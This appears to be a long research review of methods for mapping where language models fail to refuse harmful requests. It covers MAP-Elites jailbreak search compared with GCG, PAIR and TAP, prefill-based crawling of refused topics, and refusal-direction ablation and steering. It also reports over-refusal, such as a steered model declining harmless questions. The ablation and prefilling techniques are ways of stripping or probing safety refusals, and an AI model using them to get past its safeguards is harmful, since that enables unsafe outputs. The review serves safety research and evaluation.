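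For each model, the search started from 100 prompts covering ten categories of harm and tried 15,000 variations at a temperature of 0.7. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each response safe or unsafe in every category, with a confidence score for each rating. The response's overall score, which the researchers call Alignment Deviation, is its score in the worst category. It runs from 0 to 1, and they treat anything above 0.5 as a failure.

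| Model | Cells filled | Share of grid | Filled cells above 0.5 | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.0% | 370 (93.9%) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.3% | 146 (64.3%) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.3% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere except in narrow bands at a few levels of authority framing. GPT-OSS-20B's failures clustered in two regions: among direct requests with little or moderate authority framing, and along the edge of the grid where authority framing was strongest. Between these regions, high and low scores were often adjacent. GPT-5-Mini's scores were nearly uniform.

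Munshi and colleagues gave four other methods the same budget: random sampling, GCG, PAIR and TAP. GCG optimises a string of tokens against the target model, while PAIR and TAP use a second language model to revise prompts based on the target's responses.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: share of grid filled | Llama-3-8B: cells above 0.5 | GPT-OSS-20B: share of grid filled | GPT-OSS-20B: cells above 0.5 |
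|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
| GCG | 7.2% | 173 | 34.7% | 0 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

All five methods reached the maximum score of 1.00 on Llama-3-8B, so they would have tied in a comparison of worst cases. MAP-Elites found the most failing cells in both Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, but PAIR filled nearly as much of Llama's grid and far more of GPT-OSS-20B's. One of the table's entries for GCG must be wrong, because it lists 173 failing cells but 7.2% of the grid is only 45 cells. On GPT-5-Mini, no method scored above 0.50.

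### What a failing cell shows

Each cell keeps only its worst result, so a failing cell shows that the model failed at least once there. It doesn't show how often. Llama's 15,000 prompts come to about 38 for each filled cell. If every prompt had a 7% chance of producing a harmful answer, wherever it lay on the grid, the share of cells with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 0.94, or 94%,

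which is what the map shows. For GPT-OSS-20B, with about 66 prompts per filled cell, a 1.5% chance would make 63% of cells fail. These are not estimates of the models' real failure rates, since the search spreads its prompts unevenly and builds on its successes. But a map that is almost entirely red is compatible with a model that usually refuses.

Some of the stored scores will also be too high by chance, as in any search that selects prompts by their results. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, correct for this by retesting each stored example 512 times and drawing a new grid from the median results. Munshi and colleagues report no such correction, although they ran their models at a temperature where the same prompt can get different responses.

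Repeated searches of the same model can also give different results. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) mapped four generations of Google's Gemma models three times each, changing only the search's random seed. For Gemma 2, 11% of cybercrime entries drew a harmful answer in one run, 81% in another and 50% in the third. Overall rates varied less, and Gemma 3 had a higher rate than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. Munshi and colleagues found similar variation when they mapped five more models three times each with a smaller search budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about 85 failing cells, with a standard deviation of 1, but Mistral Large 3 had 146, with a standard deviation of 77. A single run can therefore misidentify a model's weak regions even if it ranks models correctly.

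A map of harmful answers also differs from a map of refusals because a model can answer a prompt without saying anything harmful. Mitra's first version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The second version also required the judge to call the response harmful, which cut the rates by a half to two-thirds. Gemma 4 failed to refuse 34% of the stored prompts but gave harmful answers to only 12%. Mitra's two judges, like those in the study of translated requests, agreed less about harm (a kappa of 0.15 on 52 responses) than about refusal (96% agreement). However, Mitra had picked those responses for their high scores, which tends to lower kappa.

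GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50 may come partly from the scoring. Munshi and colleagues list a setting that gives equal weight to the judges' votes and to their average probability. If the score is the average of the two, a response that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.5. GCG's results on GPT-OSS-20B also stopped at exactly 0.50, which fits this explanation. The ceiling would still reflect well on GPT-5-Mini, because it would mean that the judges never both voted "unsafe". The researchers suggest that the model has a special kind of safety training, but the ceiling would not show this. An average of 0.47 would also not mean that the model's answers were moderately harmful.

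### Coordinates and empty cells

GPT-5-Mini determined each prompt's place on the grid by rating it for indirectness and authority framing. It also wrote variations of prompts and was one of the three targets. Munshi and colleagues do not compare its ratings with human ratings.

The rater's habits could create patterns that look like properties of the target. If GPT-5-Mini usually gives ratings in multiples of 0.05, four of the grid's 25 rows would stay nearly empty, because each row is 0.04 wide and the rows starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76 contain no such multiple. Llama's narrow bands of low scores, at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, are close to three of these rows. Munshi and colleagues interpret abrupt changes like these as thresholds at which models recognise authority, but the rater's rounding could also explain them. Rating the same prompts with a different model would help to decide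 between the two explanations.

Because the subject of the request is not one of the axes, a cell about malware can be next to one about self-harm, and a sharp change between neighbouring cells may reflect the subject rather than the framing. Mitra's Gemma grid avoids this problem by making the category of harm an axis.

Empty cells are hard to interpret. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell might stay empty because no example belongs there or because the search failed to find one. The first reason can't explain most of the gaps in GPT-OSS-20B's map. The coordinates depend only on the prompt, so the prompts that filled 452 cells for GPT-5-Mini would fall in the same cells for GPT-OSS-20B. They could therefore fill at least 225 of the cells missing from its map.

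Some cells may be empty because the model responded safely. The search required a score of at least 0.05 to fill an empty cell, which seems to mean that it discarded completely safe responses. That would raise the share of filled cells that fail. The share also depends heavily on the search method. For GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and only 18.5% of them scored above 0.5, compared with 64.3% for MAP-Elites.

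Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, builds each prompt from labelled parts that determine its cell in the grid, so no model has to assign it. Mitra found different weaknesses in four models, but filled only 36 of the 216 cells and judged responses by whether they contained stock refusal phrases.

### Can an input defence erase a failing region?

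Munshi and colleagues argue that the failing regions would remain under any continuous input defence. Such a defence rewrites or filters a prompt before the model receives it, and small changes to the prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version. Their argument builds on a theorem that Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues proved in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026). If the space of prompts is all in one piece and a continuous defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged, then at least one prompt exactly at the safety threshold must also pass through unchanged.

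In a toy case, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's position is its harm score, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged. This guarantees little, because the defence can still make every prompt above the threshold safe, for example by moving 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.1. To show that a harmful region survives, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that harm rises more steeply past the threshold than the defence can reduce it.

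*Manifold of Failure* tests a related bound. Let d be a prompt's distance from the safe region, L the fastest rate at which the harm score changes across the grid, and K the most that the defence stretches the distance between two prompts. Then

harm score after the defence ≥ 0.5 − L × K × d.

The researchers tried three defences on Llama-3-8B and found no violations of the bound. However, they estimate L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more. For a prompt one cell away from the safe region, d is 0.04 in the grid's units, and the bound is about 0.5 − 3.5 = −3. Harm scores cannot be below 0, so no result could have violated this bound.

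The defences also had more effect than the share of filled cells above 0.5 suggests. That share stayed between 89% and 94%, compared with 93.9% before, but many cells were no longer filled. Of the cells that originally failed, 76.5% still failed behind a filter for unusual text, 70.0% behind a paraphraser and 27.3% behind a system that rewrote prompts according to written principles. Some of the rest were empty afterwards, so we can't count them all as fixed.

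The argument's smoothness assumption also fits poorly with the abrupt changes that Munshi and colleagues report. A smooth enough surface can join any finite set of scores, but sharper jumps make L larger and the bound weaker. Bhatt and colleagues state that their results don't cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, or safety training. Many deployed systems use such classifiers. The theorem doesn't apply to the GPT-5-Mini map either, because no cell there is above the threshold.

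### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

A grid can only show differences along the axes its designer chose. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, instead try to get the model to name the topics it refuses. Their method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, relies on prefilling, where the tester writes the first words of a model's reply and the model continues from there. It begins with a single generic seed, "a sensitive topic", and repeats three stages:

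1. **Generation.** The crawler opens the model's reply as though the model were about to list topics to avoid. In reasoning models, it opens the chain of thought instead. It keeps the first ten items the model adds.
2. **Removing duplicates.** It compares the new items with those already found, using numerical representations of their meaning.
3. **Testing for refusal.** The model writes six requests about each new item and then responds to them. If it refuses to write or fulfil at least three of the six, the item counts as refused and becomes a seed for later rounds.

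The third stage is necessary because a prefilled opening can lead a model to list topics that it would readily discuss. The stage's threshold of three refusals in six is rough. If a model refuses 30% of requests about a topic, the topic still has a 26% chance of reaching the threshold. Finally, a language model groups the items into topics.

Rager and colleagues measured what the crawler misses by running it on Tülu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data. The crawler found 30 of the 36 topics in those data (83%), according to the paper's text and table, though its abstract gives 31. Asking the model directly what it refuses found 28 with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic in the categories about harm, such as privacy and malicious uses. The topics they missed mostly concern the form of a request, such as inviting the model to share a dream.

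This test measures how many known topics the crawler found, but not how many of the topics it listed were wrong. It also compares the crawler's list with what Tülu's developers trained the model to refuse, which may differ from what the model actually refuses.

### What the crawler found in other models

The crawler's advantage over plain asking was much clearer for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model. The crawler found that the model refused requests about Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests, censorship and the Chinese political system, none of which came up when the researchers simply asked. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered requests on these topics. The models' refusals were much more alike for crime, weapons and self-harm.

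Since DeepSeek-R1-70B started out as Llama, the political refusals must have come from its later training. The crawler can't tell whether anyone intended them.

Perplexity had released its own version of the model, R1-1776, with further training to remove political censorship. That training seemed to have worked at full precision. But when Rager and colleagues crawled a version with its weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory, it refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the full-precision model refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the rounded version. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model, so its results didn't apply to the version users were getting. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

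Rager and colleagues note on their project page that the crawler finds only topics a model can put into words, and that a model may consistently refuse something without ever listing it. The method also needs an interface that allows prefilling, which OpenAI, Google's Gemini and Grok did not offer.

### Differences within a topic

A map of refusals that lists only topics, such as "protests", can miss differences within a topic. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. In a second experiment, requests to help organise collective action drew more refusals than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government.

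Liu and colleagues chose these comparisons because research on Chinese censorship had found that it targets collective action more than criticism. Matched prompts can test a suspected distinction precisely, but their main weakness for mapping is that someone has to suspect the distinction first. The crawler can find topics that nobody thought to test.

Even a complete list of refusals would miss slanted answers. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared three generations of one model family on questions that are politically sensitive in China. Refusals fell from 25% to 0%, while the answers moved closer to the Chinese government's position. A single judge model scored the slant, and such judges agreed with a human rater only 54 to 57% of the time on a related task, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The crawler would have recorded no refusals on these questions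 for the newest generation, just as it would for a model that answered them accurately.

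## Is refusal controlled by a single direction inside the model?

In the open models researchers have tested, changing the activations along one direction is usually enough to turn safety refusals on or off. However, many different directions can do this, and none shows which prompts lie near the refusal boundary.

The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families.

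### Finding a direction and testing it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position, let a be the average activation for the harmful instructions and b the average for the harmless ones. The difference in means is

v = a − b,

and dividing v by its length gives the direction r. If a = (4, 5, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1), then v = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

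Each layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. The researchers tested the candidates on 64 more instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little effect on the model's other behaviour. They then ran two experiments with it.

The first was steering by addition, which replaces each activation x at one layer with x + v. If x = (3, 1, 2), the result is (6, 5, 2), and the projection onto r rises from 2.6 to 7.6. Models then refused harmless instructions that they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

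The second was ablation, which removes whatever part of an activation lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r.

For the same x, the calculation is:

1. The projection is x · r = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6.
2. The part along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0).
3. Subtracting it leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2).

The projection of x′ onto r is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, and the third coordinate hasn't changed, because r's third coordinate is zero. The researchers did this at every layer so that later layers couldn't add the direction back. Before ablation, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterwards, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers.

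### What the two experiments show about cause

A difference between average activations is only a correlation, so the two experiments test whether the direction affects behaviour. Addition tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to cause a refusal, and ablation tests whether refusals depend on it. Both tests are useful because the direction could be enough to cause a refusal even if the model can also refuse without it. Similarly, if either of two smoke detectors can set off a building's alarm, disconnecting one doesn't stop the other from doing so.

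Neither experiment shows what the direction represents. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so r could represent harm, danger or the decision to refuse, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Later work found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by comparing harmful prompts a model refuses with harmful prompts it answers, although the refused prompts may still be more harmful.

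The direction may not be unique either. The researchers tried many candidates and kept the best, and they describe their result as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find such directions.

Ablation can affect more than refusal. In a later experiment with Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

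### Cones of refusal directions

That experiment comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of calculating a direction from averages, they searched for directions with two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling.** The more of the direction one adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse. Subtracting it has the opposite effect.
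- **Surgical ablation.** Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it had refused, but leaves its responses to harmless requests as they were.

They combined these requirements into a single number to minimise, called a loss:

loss = w₁ × (ablation error) + w₂ × (addition error) + w₃ × (side effects).

The ablation error is high if the model still refuses harmful requests with the direction removed. The addition error is high if the model still answers harmless requests with the direction added. The last term measures how much ablation changes the responses to harmless requests. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts toward the loss. The search starts from a random direction and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss, without changing the model.

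Ablating the directions found this way worked about as well as ablating the difference in means, and adding them caused more refusals. They also had smaller side effects. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell to 56.7, compared with 52.8 for the difference in means.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of working directions. They chose several directions at right angles to one another, e₁ to eₙ, and considered every combination

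c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ, where no c is negative.

These combinations form a cone with the chosen directions as its edges. With two edges, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The definition excludes negative values because reversing a refusal direction would make refusal less likely.

The search adjusted the cone's edges until they and random directions between them had both properties. To test each cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. But the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions increased, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions.

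A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several ways of deciding to refuse. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above 3. The directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) are at right angles, but adding either one to the activation raises the first coordinate. Ablating either one from (4, 0, 0) cuts the first coordinate to 2, so the model stops refusing. Every direction between them works at least as well, so the toy model has a two-dimensional cone even though its decision depends on only one coordinate.

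The toy model's cone also disappears as dimensions are added. With five edges spaced evenly around the first coordinate's axis, ablating one edge removes only a fifth of that coordinate, leaving 3.2, so the model still refuses. Real models also got harder to control near the edges of larger cones, so this simple explanation may account for part of the result.

### When directions are independent

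To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues found another direction that controls refusal, at right angles to the difference in means. Ablating either direction lowered the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction in later layers. Directions at right angles can therefore still affect each other, because each layer computes new values from the whole activation.

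They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Directions u and v meet it if, at every layer,

- cos(x, u) is the same whether or not v is ablated, and
- cos(x, v) is the same whether or not u is ablated.

They added a term to the loss that penalized breaking this rule, then searched again. In several models they found multiple directions that approximately met the standard, and ablating any one of them reduced refusals much more than ablating a random direction. Each new direction had to be independent of all earlier ones, and later directions tended to work less well.

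In Gemma 2 2B, each additional one of these directions ablated reduced refusals further, and ablating four reduced them more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. These results are better evidence than the cones are that refusal in this model has more than one internal cause.

The evidence still has gaps. The searches enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt, and all used the same target responses. A search can also find directions that would change a model's behaviour but that ordinary prompts rarely affect. The researchers showed that specially optimised prompt text could weaken one of the directions, but they didn't show that everyday requests do.

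### How many directions are needed?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal, which is different from how many can control it. They added or ablated one, two, three or five directions at once and looked for the point after which extra directions brought little improvement.

For safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, that point was one direction. Three ways of calculating the direction controlled refusal about equally well. These results fit both earlier papers, since one direction is enough but many directions work.

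The result didn't extend to refusals that Wang and colleagues produced by instructing the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions about physics. Even five directions together did not reliably control these refusals. Each test used only 50 prompts, though, and the larger sets of directions are hard to judge because ablating three or more made some of Qwen's responses incoherent. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) also reports multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in the newer Qwen 3 reasoning models.

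One direction may often be enough because the refusals in the training data are repetitive. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) explains that teaching a model the first token of a refusal pushes the final activation towards values that make that token more likely. If every refusal in the data begins with "I'm sorry", these pushes share a large component.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. For the opening tokens in the training data,

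stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token).

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations and made refusals harder to remove by ablating one direction. The changes from training only partly matched the model's refusal direction, so repeated openings are probably not the whole explanation.

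### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues calculated 11 directions, mentioned in the first section, to find out whether different kinds of refusal use the same direction. Their categories include hate speech, incomplete questions, help with crimes, tasks beyond the model's abilities and "humanising" requests, which treat the model as a person.

The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, and 0.13 between general safety refusals and incomplete questions. Directions calculated from different samples of the same category had average similarities of at least 0.95, so random variation in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences between categories.

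Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues emphasise results at a steering strength where Gemma refused 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. That similarity is weak evidence, because any strong enough push towards refusal would make the model refuse nearly everything. Their results at lower strengths are more informative. The table shows five directions at strengths that produced similar rates of over-refusal.

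| Direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Humanising requests | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported tasks | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Indeterminate questions | 60 | 98% | 71% |

Some directions needed twice the strength to reach about the same combination of the two rates. At a fixed strength of 30, the refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% across directions.

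The effect of weak steering is harder to judge because the researchers selected prompts based on the model's earlier responses, so that it had refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. When they ran Llama again without steering, it refused only 26% of the harmless prompts. As in the searches for over-refusals, some of the selected refusals didn't happen again.

### How different directions can have the same effect

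The toy case in the first section showed that directions can differ mainly in parts that don't affect refusal. A difference in means is likely to have such parts, because it includes everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts. For example, refused hate-speech prompts differ from answered harmless ones both in topic and in whether the model is about to refuse. Each of the 11 directions may therefore combine a shared refusal part with a part specific to its topic.

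The toy model also implies that ablation should work less well than addition. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the coordinate that controls refusal, adding enough of it can raise that coordinate by any amount. Ablation has no adjustable strength, and ablating the direction from an activation that lies along the coordinate reduces the coordinate by only 0.5², or a quarter.

The ablation results fit this prediction. On a mixed set of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, ablating any one of the 11 directions stopped between 0% and 14% of the refusals. A direction calculated from a mixture of categories stopped more, as one would expect if the topics partly cancelled out, but it is unclear how many more. The paper's main text gives 81% for such a direction, whereas its appendix gives an average of 46% over five mixed samples and lists 81% as the best result for prompts chosen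 in another way.

Joad and colleagues also looked for the shared part with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few active features out of thousands. For each of the 11 refusal categories, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists, depending on the layer, but lists this long probably include many features that barely distinguish the two groups. Steering with only ten features per category also raised both kinds of refusal, which is better evidence for a shared part.

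The topic part does affect the reasons a model gives. When the researchers steered Gemma with the humanising direction, all 25 responses they classified cited the model's limitations. With the general safety direction, all 25 cited harm or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which most often gave safety reasons even with the humanising direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar result for two directions, one from questions a model lacks the knowledge to answer and one from unsafe requests. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, but the stated reasons differed.

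### What ablation left behind

In another experiment, Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction and tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category that it had previously refused. Gemma stopped refusing all of the prompts about crimes, hate speech and inappropriate topics. But it still declined 34% of the incomplete questions and 45% of the requests in each of the indeterminate, unsupported and humanising categories.

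So these responses depend at least partly on something other than the single direction. Many of them are hardly refusals in the safety sense, since a reply requesting a missing document doesn't involve assessing whether the user's request is dangerous. The result limits the single-direction claim but doesn't contradict it for harmful requests.

The researchers also report that ablation brought over-refusal close to zero, but their test could not show a reduction because it used only harmless prompts that Gemma had already answered.

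The paper's "over-refusal" direction describes correct refusals, so it is less informative about over-refusal than its name suggests. The category comes from XSTest, but according to the paper's appendix, the refused side consists of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

### Where over-refusals sit

If over-refusals and correct refusals used the same direction, ablating it would remove both. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They placed alarming sentences inside ordinary tasks, such as translating a question about making a poison gas or judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. They counted a refusal of such a task as an over-refusal, even if the sentence was harmful. Some people would disagree about the translation, since it could help someone who can't read the original.

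Ablating a direction calculated from harmful requests cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. A second comparison covered both kinds of refusal:

| Intervention | Over-refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Ablating one direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steering that depends on the task | 0% | 30% |

Ablating one direction lowered the over-refusal rate by 30 percentage points, but it also lowered the correct refusal rate by 45 points, so it is a poor way to fix over-refusal. The task-dependent method did better but still removed more than half of the correct refusals.

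Maskey and colleagues explain the difference by where the prompts lie in activation space. In the middle layers, activations clustered by task. Over-refused translation requests were close to other translation requests, not to the harmful requests that the model refused. The researchers measured the clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean clearer groups. The score reached 0.45 when prompts were grouped by task, but only 0.17 when prompts within a task were grouped by whether the model refused or answered them.

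The clusters are less surprising than they look, because every prompt for a given task used the same instruction, such as "Translate the following sentence". A classifier could therefore identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer. Any translation request would probably fall in the translation cluster, whether or not the model refused it. The clusters still show that a prompt can be refused even when it is far from the refused harmful requests.

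It is less certain that over-refusal has a different direction for each task. The original analysis included only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The researchers later extended the analysis to 12 tasks and two more models, and measured how much of the variation among the tasks' directions a single direction captured.

| Model | Over-refusal directions | Correct-refusal directions |
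|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Correct refusals were easier to summarise with one direction in all three models, but the gap was large only in Llama.

Estimates of how closely the two kinds of refusal align also vary widely. In the larger analysis, the cosine similarity between the over-refusal and correct-refusal directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3. A similar calculation by Joad and colleagues for Gemma 2 gave about 0.1. These analyses used different prompts as well as different models. The over-refused tasks in the study by Maskey and colleagues often contained harmful sentences, which could make their activations more like those of harmful requests.

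### From a direction to the refusal boundary

A direction would give a simple map of the boundary if a prompt's refusal probability depended only on its projection. The relationship might be

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(x · r − t),

where k sets how quickly refusal becomes more likely and t is the projection at which p = 0.5. The boundary would then be a flat surface in activation space, made up of all the points whose projection is t. A tester could estimate p(x) from one reading of the activations, without sampling many responses.

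The addition and ablation experiments show that large changes along a direction alter behaviour, mostly for prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but they don't test this formula. To test it, researchers would need to measure p(x) by repeated sampling for many borderline prompts and check whether t is the same for different subjects and tasks.

Existing evidence suggests that projecting a model's activations onto a single direction helps predict refusal but is not enough on its own. In word-swap experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the words that moved activations most towards refusal tended to cause refusals. But RASS, the search method that ranks prompts by their activations, found few over-refusals in newer models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared 70 harmful requests that a small Qwen model either refused or answered. The best single direction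 distinguished the two outcomes with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using the whole activation scored about 0.85.

Steering also moves the boundary imprecisely. When Joad and colleagues raised the strength of Gemma's crime direction from 10 to 30, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 95% to 98%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22% to 66%. In signal detection terms, the model became much more inclined to refuse (c fell from about −0.4 to −1.2) and less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.6).

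A better direction might avoid some of this loss. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their direction on XSTest. At any given rate of over-refusal, it made models refuse more of the harmful prompts than the difference in means did. Joad and colleagues may therefore have found nearly identical trade-offs partly because they calculated all 11 directions in the same way.

These experiments also mostly used small or older models. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, dates from before mid-2024, and most of the later work used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Arditi et al. and Joad et al. both warn that their results may not apply to larger models. If a deployed system uses a separate safety classifier, researchers also could not learn anything about the requests it blocks from a direction inside the main model.

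Even a flat boundary in activation space could look irregular to someone writing prompts, because a small change in wording can change the activations a lot. A tester would still have to run each wording through the model to find out which side of the boundary it was on.

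## Do models recognise harm that they fail to refuse?

Often they do, in the sense that their activations differ between harmful and harmless requests even when they answer both. The evidence comes from open models with up to 20 billion parameters and is weakest for languages that are rare in the models' training data.

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and still not refused. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but the model's internal state should differ between the two cases. In this invented example, each request has a harm score, which is its projection onto a harmfulness direction, and the model refuses any request that scores above 5.

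| Language | Harmless requests (invented scores) | Harmful requests (invented scores) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Language A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4, 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Language B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 of 4 |

The model refuses equally rarely in languages A and B. In A, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the model recognises the harm, but most harmful requests score below the refusal threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would make the model refuse all four harmful requests and no harmless ones. In B, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, and the same change would make the model refuse two harmful requests and two harmless ones.

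Researchers often measure this separation with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is 1 in language A and 0.53 in language B.

### A harmfulness signal and a refusal signal

The idea that recognising harm and refusing can be separate inside a model draws heavily on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes a few tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these extra tokens.

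At each position, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations on requests it handled wrongly with its activations on harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless ones it answered. At the last token of the input, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The activations therefore reflected harm first and the model's response a few tokens later.

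Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that result alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. The researchers therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

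For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, since a push towards refusal wouldn't produce the word "Certainly". Whether the refusal direction also affects judgement is less clear. Adding it produced "No" for the bomb request too, probably because it makes words of refusal more likely, and not because the bomb now seemed harmless, as a literal reading of "No" would suggest. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may work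 in this shallow way.

The causal result has also held up better in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which used a random direction of equal strength for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none.

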